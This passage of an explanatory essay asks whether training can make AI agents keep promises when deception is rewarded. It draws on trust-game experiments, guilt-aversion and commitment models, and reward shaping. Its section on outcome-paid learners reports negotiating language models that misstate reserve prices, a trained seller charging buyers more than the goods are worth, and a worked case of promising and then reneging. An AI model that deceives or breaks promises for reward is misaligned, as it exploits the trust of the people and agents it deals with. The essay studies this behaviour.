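# Training AI Agents to Keep Promises When Deception Is Rewarded

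## What a promise changes in a game, and why breaking it can pay

A promise is a statement to another party that one will take a certain action, made so that the other party can count on it. Courts do not enforce most promises. When a colleague promises a draft by Friday or a buyer promises to pay on delivery, the other side acts before knowing whether the promise will be kept. People keep many such promises even when breaking them would earn money and nobody could punish them. Companies now deploy AI agents, large language models that send messages, negotiate and make payments in pursuit of a goal, and these agents make promises to people and to one another. Developers train many of them by rewarding results. Can training give such an agent a reason to keep its word when breaking it would earn a higher reward?

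The problem arises only where interests partly conflict. Two parties who want exactly the same outcome have no reason to break promises to each other, and two parties who can gain only at each other's expense have no reason to believe any. Between those extremes lies the mixed-motive game, an interaction in which the players gain from cooperating but each can also gain at the others' expense. ("Game" is the economists' word for any situation in which one party's result depends on what the others do.)

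### The trust game

*Promises & Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studies promises in a game simple enough to solve by hand. Two strangers, A and B, play it once for real money. A can stay out, which gives each player $5, or go in, which lets B choose how to divide the money. B can either take $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, in which case A gets $12 unless the die comes up 1.

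| A's choice | B's choice | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | no effect | 5 | 5 |
| In | Don't roll | 0 | 14 |
| In | Roll | 12 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 (10 on average) | 10 |

The die hides B's choice. Charness and Dufwenberg had in mind a partnership in which one side cannot see how hard the other works, so a bad result might come from laziness or bad luck. If A goes in and ends up with nothing, A cannot tell whether B declined to roll or rolled a 1. The experimenters rolled a die for every B, whatever B had chosen, so the other participants could not tell either. B therefore has no reason to fear revenge or a damaged reputation.

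Economists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Suppose both players care only about their own money. If A goes in, B gets 14 by not rolling and 10 by rolling, so B does not roll. A can work this out beforehand and stays out, because going in would yield 0 and staying out yields 5. Both end up with 5, although a roll would have given each of them 10 on average. An A who is unsure about B should go in only if the chance of a roll is greater than one half, because 10 times that chance must exceed 5.

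### Why B's promise should change nothing

Now suppose B sends A a written promise to roll before A chooses. The promise is cheap talk, meaning it costs nothing to send and doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Once A is in, B still prefers the 14 from not rolling to the 10 from rolling. A knows this, so A should ignore the promise and stay out.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a message, and B's promise fails both. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what it says once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. B's promise fails the first test because if A believes it and goes in, B earns more by not rolling. It fails the second because honest and dishonest B's both want A to go in, and so would write the same note. B gets 5 if A stays out, and if A goes in, B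 gets 10 by rolling or 14 by not rolling.

Plenty of talk passes both tests. Two friends who want to eat together, and do not much care where, can settle it with one sentence, since neither gains by naming one restaurant and going to another. A harder case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag too does best by keeping the promise. It is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt stag, since rabbits then yield 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the other hunter should not believe such a message. Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but still suspected that talk would do a good deal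 to get both to hunt stag.

They also warned against reading "cheap" as "powerless". Talk does not touch the payoffs directly, but a listener who acts on it changes what everybody earns. In the trust game a believed promise is worth 5 to a B who keeps it and 9 to a B who breaks it, and that difference is the root of the trouble. (Many of the real A's and B's did not play as the selfish solution predicts, and the explanations for human promise-keeping start from that fact.)

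### The gain from breaking

B's temptation has an exact size. With A in, rolling earns 10 and not rolling earns 14, so the gain from breaking is 4. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, give the general formula for games in which every player announces an action and then chooses one in private. Write $\hat a_i$ for the action player $i$ announced, $\hat a_{-i}$ for what the others announced, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. Then

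$$\text{gain from breaking}_i = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, \hat a_{-i}) - u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_{-i}).$$

The first term is the most that player $i$ could earn from any action while the others do as they announced. The second is what player $i$ earns by also doing as announced. The gain is never negative, because keeping the promise is always an available action. If the gain is zero, player $i$ can't earn more by breaking the promise.

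The same promise can be tempting to break in one situation and not in another. A hunter who has promised to go after the stag gains nothing by breaking the promise if the partner also goes after the stag, but gains 7 if the partner has gone for rabbits. The formula also leaves out the harm to the other player. When B breaks a promise to gain an extra 4, A loses an average of 10, and a selfish B gives that loss no weight.

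### Insincere promises, reneging, lies and contracts

One B in the experiment promised in a note to roll if A went in, adding "You have my word". A went in, but B did not roll. Nobody can tell from the note which of two things happened.

B may have planned to take the 14 all along, which makes the promise insincere. An insincere promise is deception because it misleads the listener about what the speaker intends. Or B may have meant the promise when writing it and changed plans later, which is reneging. Reneging on a sincere promise is a breach of faith, but it becomes deception only if the promisor hides the change of plans while the other party is still relying on the promise.

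Philosophers disagree about whether an insincere promise is also a lie. On the standard definition, to lie is to state what one believes to be false with the intention that the audience believe it, and a promise does not look like a statement of fact. J. L. Austin at first called a promise one does not intend to keep "perhaps misleading, probably deceitful and doubtless wrong", but not a lie. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, argues that anyone who promises to do something also asserts that they will do it, so a speaker who does not intend to do it, or believes they will not, is lying. Marsili also put test cases to ordinary speakers, whose judgments fitted this account better than its rivals. The label matters little for training an agent, since both sides count the act as deceitful.

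A statement of fact is already true or false when the speaker makes it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over groceries, and in one trial a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 stated a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. This was plainly deception, but the seller had promised nothing. Its claim could be checked against the real minimum immediately, whereas a promise can't be checked until the agent acts.

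A binding contract is another way to remove the problem, because it changes the payoffs. If a court could see B's choice and fine B more than 4 for not rolling, B would roll out of self-interest, and A could safely go in without having to trust B. The hidden die roll rules out such a contract in the trust game, but many other settings allow one.

Experimenters can distinguish a promise the agent never meant to keep from one it later abandoned only if they see the agent's plan as well as its announcement and action. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the researchers assigned the announcements and counted any departure from them as a lie, which measures willingness to deviate but not prior intent. In the follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to write a private plan, then announce an action, then act. They counted a broken promise as premeditated if the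 plan already differed from the announcement, and as impulsive if the plan matched the announcement and only the action differed. The researchers acknowledge that the private plan is also generated text and may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

### What a learner paid by outcome comes to do

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent with a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation, and an environment that returns new observations in response. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model, and the actions are the messages it writes and the moves it makes.

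Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a typical method to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 scenarios. The program ranked each set of 16 by profit, then adjusted the model to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The update did not take into account whether a message was true.

Suppose such a learner plays as B, and the A players it meets go in 90% of the time after a promise and 40% of the time without one. These figures are invented for illustration, but the averages follow from the game's payoffs.

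| B's habit | B's average earnings |
|---|---|
| Promise, then don't roll | 13.1 |
| Promise, then roll | 9.5 |
| No promise, don't roll | 8.6 |
| No promise, roll | 7.0 |

The updates push towards the top row because promising brings A in, and breaking the promise earns the speaker 4 more reward whenever A is in. This doesn't require anyone to reward deception. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that no reward term depends on the message, so training shapes what the speaker says only through the listener's behaviour. The speaker learns to use messages to influence the listener and gets no reward for making them true.

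The bargaining experiment shows something similar, though with misleading claims instead of promises. The trained model's only reward was its own share of the available surplus, and its opponent stayed fixed. A second language model rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating fell by 0.35 when the researchers trained the buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained the seller. In one seller run, the average price rose above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money. A lower rating does not necessarily mean more outright falsehoods, because when one model trained in both roles against itself, its messages stayed bland while its offers became extreme.

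These results depend heavily on the opponent, A, being fixed. If A also learns, it will find that going in after a promise earns no reward, and will stop. Garrido-Merchán concludes more generally that informative talk cannot survive training unless it is an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by departing from it alone. Otherwise, only babble that listeners ignore remains. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) reported a similar result. Cheap talk helped agents negotiate if they cared about each other's rewards, but it did not help self-interested agents, which learned to negotiate fairly only over a channel that made their proposals binding. A promise-breaking policy therefore depends on listeners who keep trusting, such as people who meet an agent once.

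Repetition can make keeping the promise the better choice. Suppose A sees every breach and stays out forever after the first. Breaking the promise then gains B 4 in the current round but loses B 5 in every later one, so B does better by keeping it if B values each round at more than 4/9 of the one before. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where simple learners in a trust game come to trust and reciprocate when they weigh the future heavily and revise their estimates slowly. Neither condition helps when the players meet only once and the choice is hidden.

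The other remedy is to change the reward. Developers often add extra terms to the task's reward to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. They usually want these terms to speed up learning without changing what the agent finally does, and Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 which terms leave the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem. Each state $s$ has a score $\Phi(s)$, and on each step from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on the future. Over a whole episode the intermediate scores cancel, so every policy gets the same total extra reward from a given starting point, and the best policy stays the best.

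A selfish B does best by breaking the promise, and by that theorem a harmless shaping term doesn't change the best policy. A motive to keep promises has to change it. An internal penalty, a term subtracted from the agent's own reward when it breaks a promise, works only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. Here the gain is 4. A penalty of 3 leaves B with 11 for breaking the promise and 10 for rolling, so B still breaks it. A penalty of 5 leaves 9 for breaking it, so B rolls. If the stakes were ten times higher, the penalty would have to exceed 40. B can also avoid the penalty by promising nothing. If A went in six times in ten without any promise, a B who stayed silent and took everything would average 10.4, compared with 9.5 for a B who promised and rolled.

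People behave as if they already had such a penalty, and experimental economists have three main possible explanations. Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect, and a promise raises what they expect. The commitment-based explanation is that people care about keeping their word, whatever the other party expects. A lying cost is the discomfort a person feels from saying something false, or from being thought to have done so, apart from any consequences.

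## Guilt aversion: keeping a promise so as not to disappoint

In the trust game, one player B promised player A that they would roll, adding, "I have morals and I'd feel bad," and then did roll. Charness and Dufwenberg base their explanation of promise-keeping on this feeling. Their explanation works only if promises raise expectations and people dislike disappointing those expectations.

### The guilt formula

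B has to guess what A expects. Let τ be B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling. This is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about someone else's belief. A roll is worth 10 to A on average, so if A goes in, B thinks A expects 10τ. If B then does not roll, A gets nothing, which is 10τ less than B thinks A expected.

How much this bothers B depends on B's sensitivity to guilt, γ. A γ of 0.5 means that B would pay 50 cents to spare A a dollar of disappointment. After guilt, not rolling is worth

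$$14 - 10\gamma\tau$$

to B. Rolling is worth 10, since Charness and Dufwenberg assume that a B who rolls feels no guilt, even if the die comes up 1. So B rolls when

$$14 - 10\gamma\tau < 10, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma\tau > 0.4.$$

The term 10γτ is an internal penalty that grows with B's belief about how much A trusts B, so adding it to a machine's reward would require an estimate of τ. The formula doesn't include whether B made a promise, so B would feel just as guilty even if B had written nothing, as long as B thought that A was counting on a roll.

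In one version of the experiment, B's who did not roll put τ at 0.45 on average, and those who rolled put it at 0.73. B rolls only if γ is above 0.4/τ, which is about 0.89 when τ is 0.45 and 0.55 when τ is 0.73. For a B with a γ of 0.7, rolling is worth 10, while not rolling is worth 10.85 at the lower τ and 8.89 at the higher one. This B therefore rolls only if A is trusting enough. A B whose γ is below 0.4 never rolls, however trusting A is.

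Ordinary game theory has no room for a player like this, because it attaches payoffs to outcomes alone. Here B's payoff also depends on what B believes about A's beliefs, and economists call the study of such cases psychological game theory. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, used it to define guilt for any finite game. Player *j* is let down by the amount

$$D_j = \max\{0,\; \text{what } j \text{ expected before play} - \text{what } j \text{ got}\},$$

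and player *i* feels guilty only about the part of it that *i* could have prevented:

$$G_{ij} = D_j - \min_{s_i} D_j, \qquad u_i = m_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \theta_{ij}\, G_{ij}.$$

The minimum is over everything *i* could have done, with luck and the other players' choices held fixed. The money *i* earns is $m_i$, and $\theta_{ij}$ is *i*'s sensitivity to guilt towards *j*, written γ in the trust game. In that game, this definition raises the threshold that γτ has to exceed from 0.4 to 0.48, because the die would have left A with nothing one time in six anyway, which reduces B's expected guilt by a sixth. The experimenters used the simpler formula, which gives 0.4.

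Battigalli and Dufwenberg called this simple guilt and distinguished it from guilt from blame, which comes from the other person's belief that one meant to let them down. In their example, Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal $2 from Cleo, who will see only that the money is gone. If Ann alone steals, simple guilt lowers her utility by 2θ, so she abstains when θ is above 1. Under guilt from blame, Cleo may be unable to tell which of them stole the money, and a thief who gets only half the blame is deterred only when θ reaches 2. The hidden die in the trust game similarly makes it harder for A to know whether B is to blame, so a B who fears only blame would feel less pressure to roll than the formula suggests.

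### Why trust and distrust both sustain themselves

Simple guilt can lead B to keep a promise. Suppose B has a γ of 0.8 and so rolls whenever τ is above 0.5. Before any message, B thinks A sees a 40% chance of a roll, so τ is 0.4. Not rolling is then worth 10.80 to B, and B doesn't roll. If B promises to roll, A expects a roll more, and B, knowing this, raises τ to 0.7. Not rolling is now worth 8.40, so B rolls. If A can follow this reasoning, A has reason to expect a roll even more, and once both are certain that B will roll, not rolling is worth only 6 to B. Charness and Dufwenberg described this process as a "self-fulfilling series of beliefs".

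For this B, the promise has become self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, but it still isn't self-signaling, because a B with no conscience would write the same note.

Distrust can also be self-fulfilling. If A is sure that B will not roll, and B knows this, then τ is 0 and the guilt term vanishes however large γ is. B therefore does not roll, which confirms A's belief and makes staying out A's better choice. A promise doesn't help if A treats it as meaningless and B knows this, because τ then does not change. Guilt aversion does not itself make people believe promises, as Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged. It only makes B respond to a promise if A believes it.

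Battigalli and Dufwenberg similarly proved that in games where everyone moves at once and luck plays no part, any pure-strategy equilibrium among selfish players remains an equilibrium when the players are prone to guilt. Their more hopeful result is that in games without luck, players with enough simple guilt can sustain any outcome for which no alternative gives every player at least as much. The trust game contains a die, so neither theorem strictly covers it, but the arithmetic above likewise shows that guilt adds a good equilibrium and leaves the bad one in place.

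Player A may be able to break the circle of distrust by going in. If A cares about money, A goes in only when a roll seems more likely than not. A B who learns that A is in can therefore infer that τ is above 0.5, and the B with a γ of 0.8 should then roll. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, suggested that promising can also start a spiral of trust where there was none, if people also feel bound by a promise that nobody expects them to keep.

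### What happened when B could write to A

Charness and Dufwenberg ran 15 sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 24 to 36 participants in each. In some sessions nobody could send a message, in some B could write anything on a sheet of paper for A to read, and in others A could write to B. In another version, staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5. That makes trust harder to earn, because A should go in only if the chance that B will roll is above 0.7. B chose without knowing whether A had gone in, so the experimenters got a decision from every B.

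After the players had made their choices, each A guessed what share of the B's had rolled, and each B guessed the average guess of the A's who had gone in. The B's guesses served as the measure of τ. Anyone within five percentage points of the right answer earned another $5.

| Payoff if A stays out | Messages | B's who rolled | Average guess (%) of B's who rolled | Average guess (%) of B's who did not |
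|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | None | 44% | 54.2 | 39.6 |
| 5 each | From B | 67% | 73.2 | 45.1 |
| 5 each | From A | 39% | 69.6 | 50.0 |
| 7 each | None | 25% | 69.4 | 41.7 |
| 7 each | From B | 49% | 66.9 | 36.9 |

Letting B write raised the share of B's who rolled by more than 20 percentage points in both versions. It also raised A's trust, with the share of A's going in rising from 56% to 74% when staying out paid 5, and from 23% to 47% when it paid 7. The share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50% in the first version and from 8% to 31% in the second. Messages from A, most of them requests to roll, had no significant effect on either player, so talk alone was evidently not enough.

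The B's guesses about what A expected of them also fit guilt aversion. In all five versions, the B's who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't, and the difference was statistically significant each time. Giving B a sheet of paper also raised the average guess, from 46 to 64 with the lower outside payoff and from 44 to 55 with the higher one.

Charness and Dufwenberg then classified B's messages, counting any statement of intent to roll as a promise. Across both versions, 79% of the B's who promised rolled, compared with 33% of those who sent empty talk or nothing. A went in 79% of the time after a promise and 37% otherwise. Most of the difference in B's behaviour came from the version with the higher outside payoff, where 83% of the B's who promised rolled and only 16% of the others did. In the other version the figures were 75% and 56%, a gap that was only marginally significant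 with so few people.

Promises had a smaller effect on beliefs. The B's who promised guessed 63 on average, and the others guessed 55. In the formula, this difference lowers the γ that B needs from about 0.73 to 0.63. For guilt alone to produce a 46-point difference in rolling, nearly half of all B's would need a γ in that narrow range, which is hard to believe. B's also chose their own messages, and those who meant to roll anyway were probably more willing to say so. Some of the gap must come from this self-selection or from another motive, such as caring about keeping one's word.

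### Beliefs that follow behaviour

The guesses may also reflect the false consensus effect, people's well-documented tendency to overestimate how many others think and act as they do. A B who rolls out of generosity may assume that most B's roll and that the A's must expect as much. That B would then report a high τ because of the choice to roll, even though τ did not motivate the choice. Charness and Dufwenberg discussed this possibility and conceded that their design could not rule it out.

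A test has to change what B believes without B's own inclinations influencing that belief. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) did this by asking A for a guess and showing it to B before B decided. The A's did not know that anybody would see their guesses, because an A who knew this and suspected B of guilt aversion would have had good reason to exaggerate.

They ran three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In the simplest, one student divided 120 Swedish kronor (about $15) with another after seeing the other's guess of how much people would give. The correlation between the guess and the gift was −0.08. In a second game, one player could hand over 50 Norwegian kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five before the partner decided how much to return. The correlation in that game was 0.09. None of the three correlations differed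 significantly from zero.

That third experiment repeated the trust game with the die, without messages. About as many A's went in as in California, and somewhat more B's rolled (61%). The B's who rolled had seen guesses averaging 42%, and those who did not roll had seen guesses averaging 46%. This small gap is the opposite of what guilt aversion predicts, and the correlation was −0.07. With only 44 pairs, this experiment alone could have missed a moderate effect. The three experiments together make a large effect unlikely, at least among strangers who have promised each other nothing.

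Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016) did find guilt aversion using the method. In *Public goods games and psychological utility*, they applied it to a game in which players choose how much to pay into a common pot. They suspected that results from simple games of giving might not carry over to games in which players have to think about one another's moves.

### Changing the expectation and leaving the promise alone

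The three Scandinavian experiments could not show whether expectations matter for keeping a promise, because nobody in them had promised anything. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, designed a game to test this. As in the trust game, B sends a message and A decides whether to go in, but chance then determines whether B is able to pay at all.

1. B writes to A. If A stays out, each gets $2.
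2. If A goes in, both learn which of two random devices they have drawn. With the reliable device B will be able to pay with probability 5/6, and with the unreliable one with probability 1/6.
3. B alone learns whether payment is possible. If it isn't, B gets $14 and A gets nothing.
4. If it is, B chooses between paying nothing and paying a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of $12. Each quarter gives A $3 and costs B $1.

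Suppose two B's have made the same promise and both have found that they can pay, but one drew the reliable device and the other the unreliable one. An A who trusts the promise completely expects $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. If the B's care only about keeping their word, they should pay the same, since they face the same choice. If they care about disappointing A, the B with the reliable device should pay more.

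The experiment involved 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played eight rounds with a new partner each time. Every B had to say what they would pay under each device, so this compares two decisions by the same person. At the end A learned whether B had been able to pay, so B could not pass off a selfish choice as an inability to pay, as the die had allowed. This removed the worry that the two devices would differ in how well they hid such a choice.

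After a promise, Bs paid $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a highly significant difference. This is the first clean evidence that people keep promises partly because of what they think others expect, since B's temperament could not have affected which device came up. But the effect is small. Bs thought A expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one, a drop of almost six dollars, yet they paid only 60 cents less. Even with the unreliable device, they paid far more than they thought A expected.

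Another reason for caution is that a student who answers for both devices side by side may feel that the two answers should differ. Ederer and Stremitzer recognised this drawback and pointed to similar results from a design in which each person answers only once.

### Guilt that needs a promise

When B had made no promise, the device had no significant effect on payments, whether B had sent empty talk or nothing at all. Ederer and Stremitzer concluded that a promise may switch guilt on, perhaps because people feel responsible for expectations that they raised themselves. They called this conditional guilt aversion. Let *a* be the fraction of the $12 that B pays and *E* the amount in dollars that B thinks A expects. Then B's payoff is

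$$U = 14 - 4a - \mu\,\frac{\gamma}{k}\,\bigl(\max\{E - 12a,\; 0\}\bigr)^k,$$

where μ is 1 if B promised and 0 if not. With μ at 0 the guilt term disappears and A's expectations no longer matter. The exponent *k* allows large disappointments to weigh more than in proportion. With *k* equal to 1, B pays either nothing or everything that A expects, depending on whether γ is above 1/3. With *k* equal to 2, B falls short of *E* by 1/(3γ) dollars, or pays nothing if that is more than *E*. A B with a γ of 0.1 who could pay any amount would give $3.85 to an A expecting $7.18, and nothing to an A expecting $1.28.

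Ederer and Stremitzer used the version with *k* equal to 2 to estimate γ for the 104 B's they had observed both with and without a promise. Just under half had a γ of zero, meaning no measurable guilt. About a quarter had a γ so high that they would pay almost exactly what they thought A expected. The rest would accept some guilt to keep more money. But the estimates depend heavily on the assumed formula, which attributes what a B pays without a promise to altruism and the increase after a promise to guilt. A B who simply cares about keeping a promise can therefore appear guilt-averse.

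The conditional model explains why the Scandinavian students ignored expectations and the Californian promisors did not. But in the original evidence, Charness and Dufwenberg found a link between guesses and rolling even where nobody could send a message. If the conditional model is right, guilt can't explain the link there.

The evidence that a promise switches on guilt aversion is weaker than the evidence that guilt aversion affects people who have promised. Ederer and Stremitzer assigned the devices at random but let B's choose whether to promise, and people who make promises may already be the ones who care about expectations. A non-significant effect also doesn't show that there was no effect. The device had a significantly larger effect after a promise than after silence, but the difference between its effects after a promise and after empty talk could have been due to chance.

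Mischkowski and colleagues avoided the self-selection by using hypothetical choices instead of real stakes. They asked nearly 800 people online to imagine that they had told a seller they would buy a product for $100 and then found it elsewhere for $85. Some had promised to buy, while others had said that they planned to but could not promise. The story also said how likely the seller thought they were to buy. Participants who had not promised put their likelihood of buying from the first seller at 10% on average when the seller was sure they would not, and at 30% when the seller was sure they would. For those who had promised, the averages were 37% and 67%. The seller's expectations therefore mattered even without a promise, which contradicts the strict conditional model, and mattered more with one. The purchase was imaginary, so participants gave up no money by saying they would buy from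 the first seller. Still, the 37% is hard to explain by expectations alone, because the seller in that case expected no purchase.

An experiment with real money cast more doubt on guilt as the reason people keep their own promises. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) varied the odds that players would get a new partner after promising, which shifted B's beliefs about what the partner expected. Among B's who had made a promise and then met a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, 47% rolled when expectations were high and 28% when they were low. But B's who still faced the person they had promised did not roll more often when expectations were higher. They rolled 51% of the time when their average τ was 0.80 and 58% of the time when it was 0.65. A later experiment of the same kind, *Guilt aversion and moral commitment* (Di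 Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2025), found men more guilt-averse than women.

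## Keeping one's word for its own sake

Guilt aversion alone can't explain why someone would keep a promise that the other side hardly expects them to keep. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) describes an experiment designed to separate guilt aversion from the commitment-based explanation, that people care about keeping their word.

### A fixed cost of breaking a promise

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, had already put the idea into a formula. A person who goes back on their word pays a fixed personal cost, κ, whatever happens to the money. For B in the trust game,

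$$U_B = m_B - \kappa\, b,$$

where $m_B$ is the money B earns, and $b$ is 1 if B breaks a promise that B made to A and 0 otherwise. Since the gain from breaking is 4, B keeps the promise if κ is above 4.

Unlike the guilt penalty 10γτ, κ doesn't depend on τ, B's estimate of how likely A thinks a roll is. This removes the circle of distrust, because a B with a κ of 5 rolls after promising even if A thinks the promise is worthless. An A who knows this B's κ can safely go in. An A who doesn't know it should go in if more than half of the B's who promise have a κ above 4. The promise itself still doesn't help A tell those B's from the rest.

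Ellingsen and Johannesson tested promises on business and economics students in Stockholm. A seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor (about $7) to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and if the seller rejected the proposal, both got nothing and the seller lost the 60. Without messages, 14 of 40 sellers invested, and buyers offered them 49 kronor on average, less than the sellers had spent. When buyers could first send a note, 16 of 30 sellers invested and the average offer was 70. The rise in investment could have been chance, but the rise in offers was statistically significant. Ten of the 16 investing sellers had received an explicit promise, usually of 80 kronor, which splits the net gain equally. All ten buyers kept their promise. Threats were carried out much less often. In another version, nine sellers threatened to reject low offers, five of them got one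 anyway, and only one of the five rejected it.

How large would κ have to be? A selfish buyer would otherwise offer nothing, so such a buyer can credibly promise any amount up to κ, and a promise that covers the seller's costs needs a κ of at least 60 kronor. A sense of fairness makes a smaller κ go further. Suppose a buyer loses β kronor of utility for each krona by which they end up ahead. Handing over one more krona costs the buyer 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so the real cost is only 1 − 2β, and κ can support an increase of

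$$\frac{\kappa}{1-2\beta}$$

in the offer, up to the fair split. With a β of 0.25, κ goes twice as far.

Ellingsen and Johannesson used this to estimate κ. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that 30% of buyers have a β of 0, 30% have a β of 0.25, and 40% offer a fair split anyway. Letting buyers write should then raise the average offer by 0.3κ + 0.3 × 2κ, or 0.9κ. The average rose by 21 kronor, which puts κ at about 24 kronor, or $3. A κ of $3 wouldn't stop a selfish B in the trust game from breaking a promise to gain $4. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 44 kronor, and they calculated it as if every buyer had made a promise.

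The experiment also left open whether the cost is really fixed or grows with the money at stake.

### Why ordinary data cannot separate the two motives

Guilt could also have made the ten buyers keep their promises, since a seller who invests after being promised 80 kronor presumably expects 80. A promise in the trust game likewise both obligates B and raises A's expectations, so if B then rolls, either could be the reason.

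The guesses that Charness and Dufwenberg collected don't show which motive led B's to roll, because a B who cares only about keeping promises, and assumes that A knows this, would also report that A expects a roll. To separate the motives, Vanberg needed B's who faced an A with high expectations but had not promised that A anything.

### Swapping partners after the promise

Vanberg created this situation by switching partners after they had talked. In each of six sessions in Jena, Germany, 32 students played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice.

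1. The students chatted in pairs, sending two short messages each. Neither knew yet who would be making the decision, and most promised to roll if it fell to them.
2. Chance made one of them B, with the same choice as in the trust game, but in euros. A had no decision to make and could not stay out.
3. In half of the pairs, the computer replaced A with an A from another pair. Only B learned of the switch. B could then read the new A's earlier chat, and B's did so 96% of the time.
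4. B chose, while A guessed what B would do. Afterwards B guessed A's guess.

Every A knew there was a 50% chance of a switch but never learned whether one had happened. An A who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations either way, and B knew this. If B's care only about A's expectations, they should roll as often for a new A who received someone else's promise as for the A to whom they made their own. If they care about keeping their own word, they should roll more often for the A they made the promise to.

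| | B still faces the original A | New A had a promise from someone else | New A had no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B promised: share who rolled | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| B promised: average τ | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| B did not promise: share who rolled | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| B did not promise: average τ | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

B's who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time when paired with the person they had promised and 54% of the time when paired with someone another player had promised. This difference was statistically significant, but the small difference in τ was not. By the formula, B rolls when γ is above 0.4/τ, which is 0.50 at a τ of 0.80 and 0.53 at a τ of 0.76. Guilt could hardly produce the gap in rolling, because almost a fifth of all B's would need a γ between 0.50 and 0.53.

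Vanberg found no sign that switched B's felt bound by other people's promises. Among switched B's who had made a promise themselves, a promise from someone else to their new A raised τ from 0.62 to 0.76. Yet they rolled 54% of the time when the new A had received a promise and 52% when the new A had not. Only 56 of these decisions involved an A without a promise, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

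B's also didn't seem to feel bound by their own promises after being switched to a new partner, since those who had promised rolled about as often as those who hadn't. The cost κ therefore seems to apply to a promise made to a particular person, not to a general declaration that one will roll. Getting acquainted doesn't seem to be enough to create this cost, since B's who had chatted without promising were no kinder to their original partner than to a new one.

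The results don't rule out guilt aversion. In Vanberg's regressions, B's with a higher τ were much more likely to roll, even after controlling for promises and switches. Guilt could explain this, but B's who had just rolled may instead have assumed that A expected them to. Vanberg also pointed out that people who care about their word may well feel guilty when they break it. The two explanations differ on whether that guilt comes from disappointing an expectation or from breaking an obligation.

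### Changing the odds of a switch

Vanberg's design varied Bs' beliefs only for those who had lost their original partner, so it couldn't show whether people keep their own promises more often when the other side expects more. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues addressed this by making the chance of a switch either 25% or 75%. An A who has received a promise has less reason to rely on it if B has probably been replaced, and B can work this out. The experimenters announced the odds only after the chat, so the odds couldn't affect who promised.

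| Chance of a switch | Average τ of B's who kept their partner | Rolled for the A they had promised | Rolled for an A promised by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 51% | 47% |
| 75% | 0.65 | 58% | 28% |

All the B's in the table had made a promise. Higher expectations raised the share who rolled only where the promise was someone else's.

These results give mixed support to the commitment-based explanation. When a switch was likely, B's kept their own promises about twice as often as other people's, 58% against 28%. When a switch was unlikely, the figures were 51% and 47%, a gap that could easily be chance. The 47% comes from only 47 decisions, so the study may have missed a real difference. The larger gap is also somewhat uncertain, since it appeared only in the last four of the eight rounds.

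Ederer and Stremitzer's evidence for guilt fits with these results better than it may seem. Their random devices moved expectations by almost six dollars but payments by only 60 cents. In the Rome experiment, τ fell by 0.15, which is worth only 1.5 tokens to A. An effect of the same relative size would be far too small to see in the 72 decisions made by promisors who kept their partner when a switch was likely. Guilt may therefore be part of why people keep their own promises, but the switching experiments suggest that having given one's word can matter much more.

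They also cast some doubt on a fixed κ. A token was worth half a euro, so breaking a promise gained B only 2 euros in Rome, compared with 4 in Jena. If κ were fixed, the Roman students should have kept more of their promises, but they kept fewer. These were different students in different countries, so this is a hint at most.

### Promises or agreements

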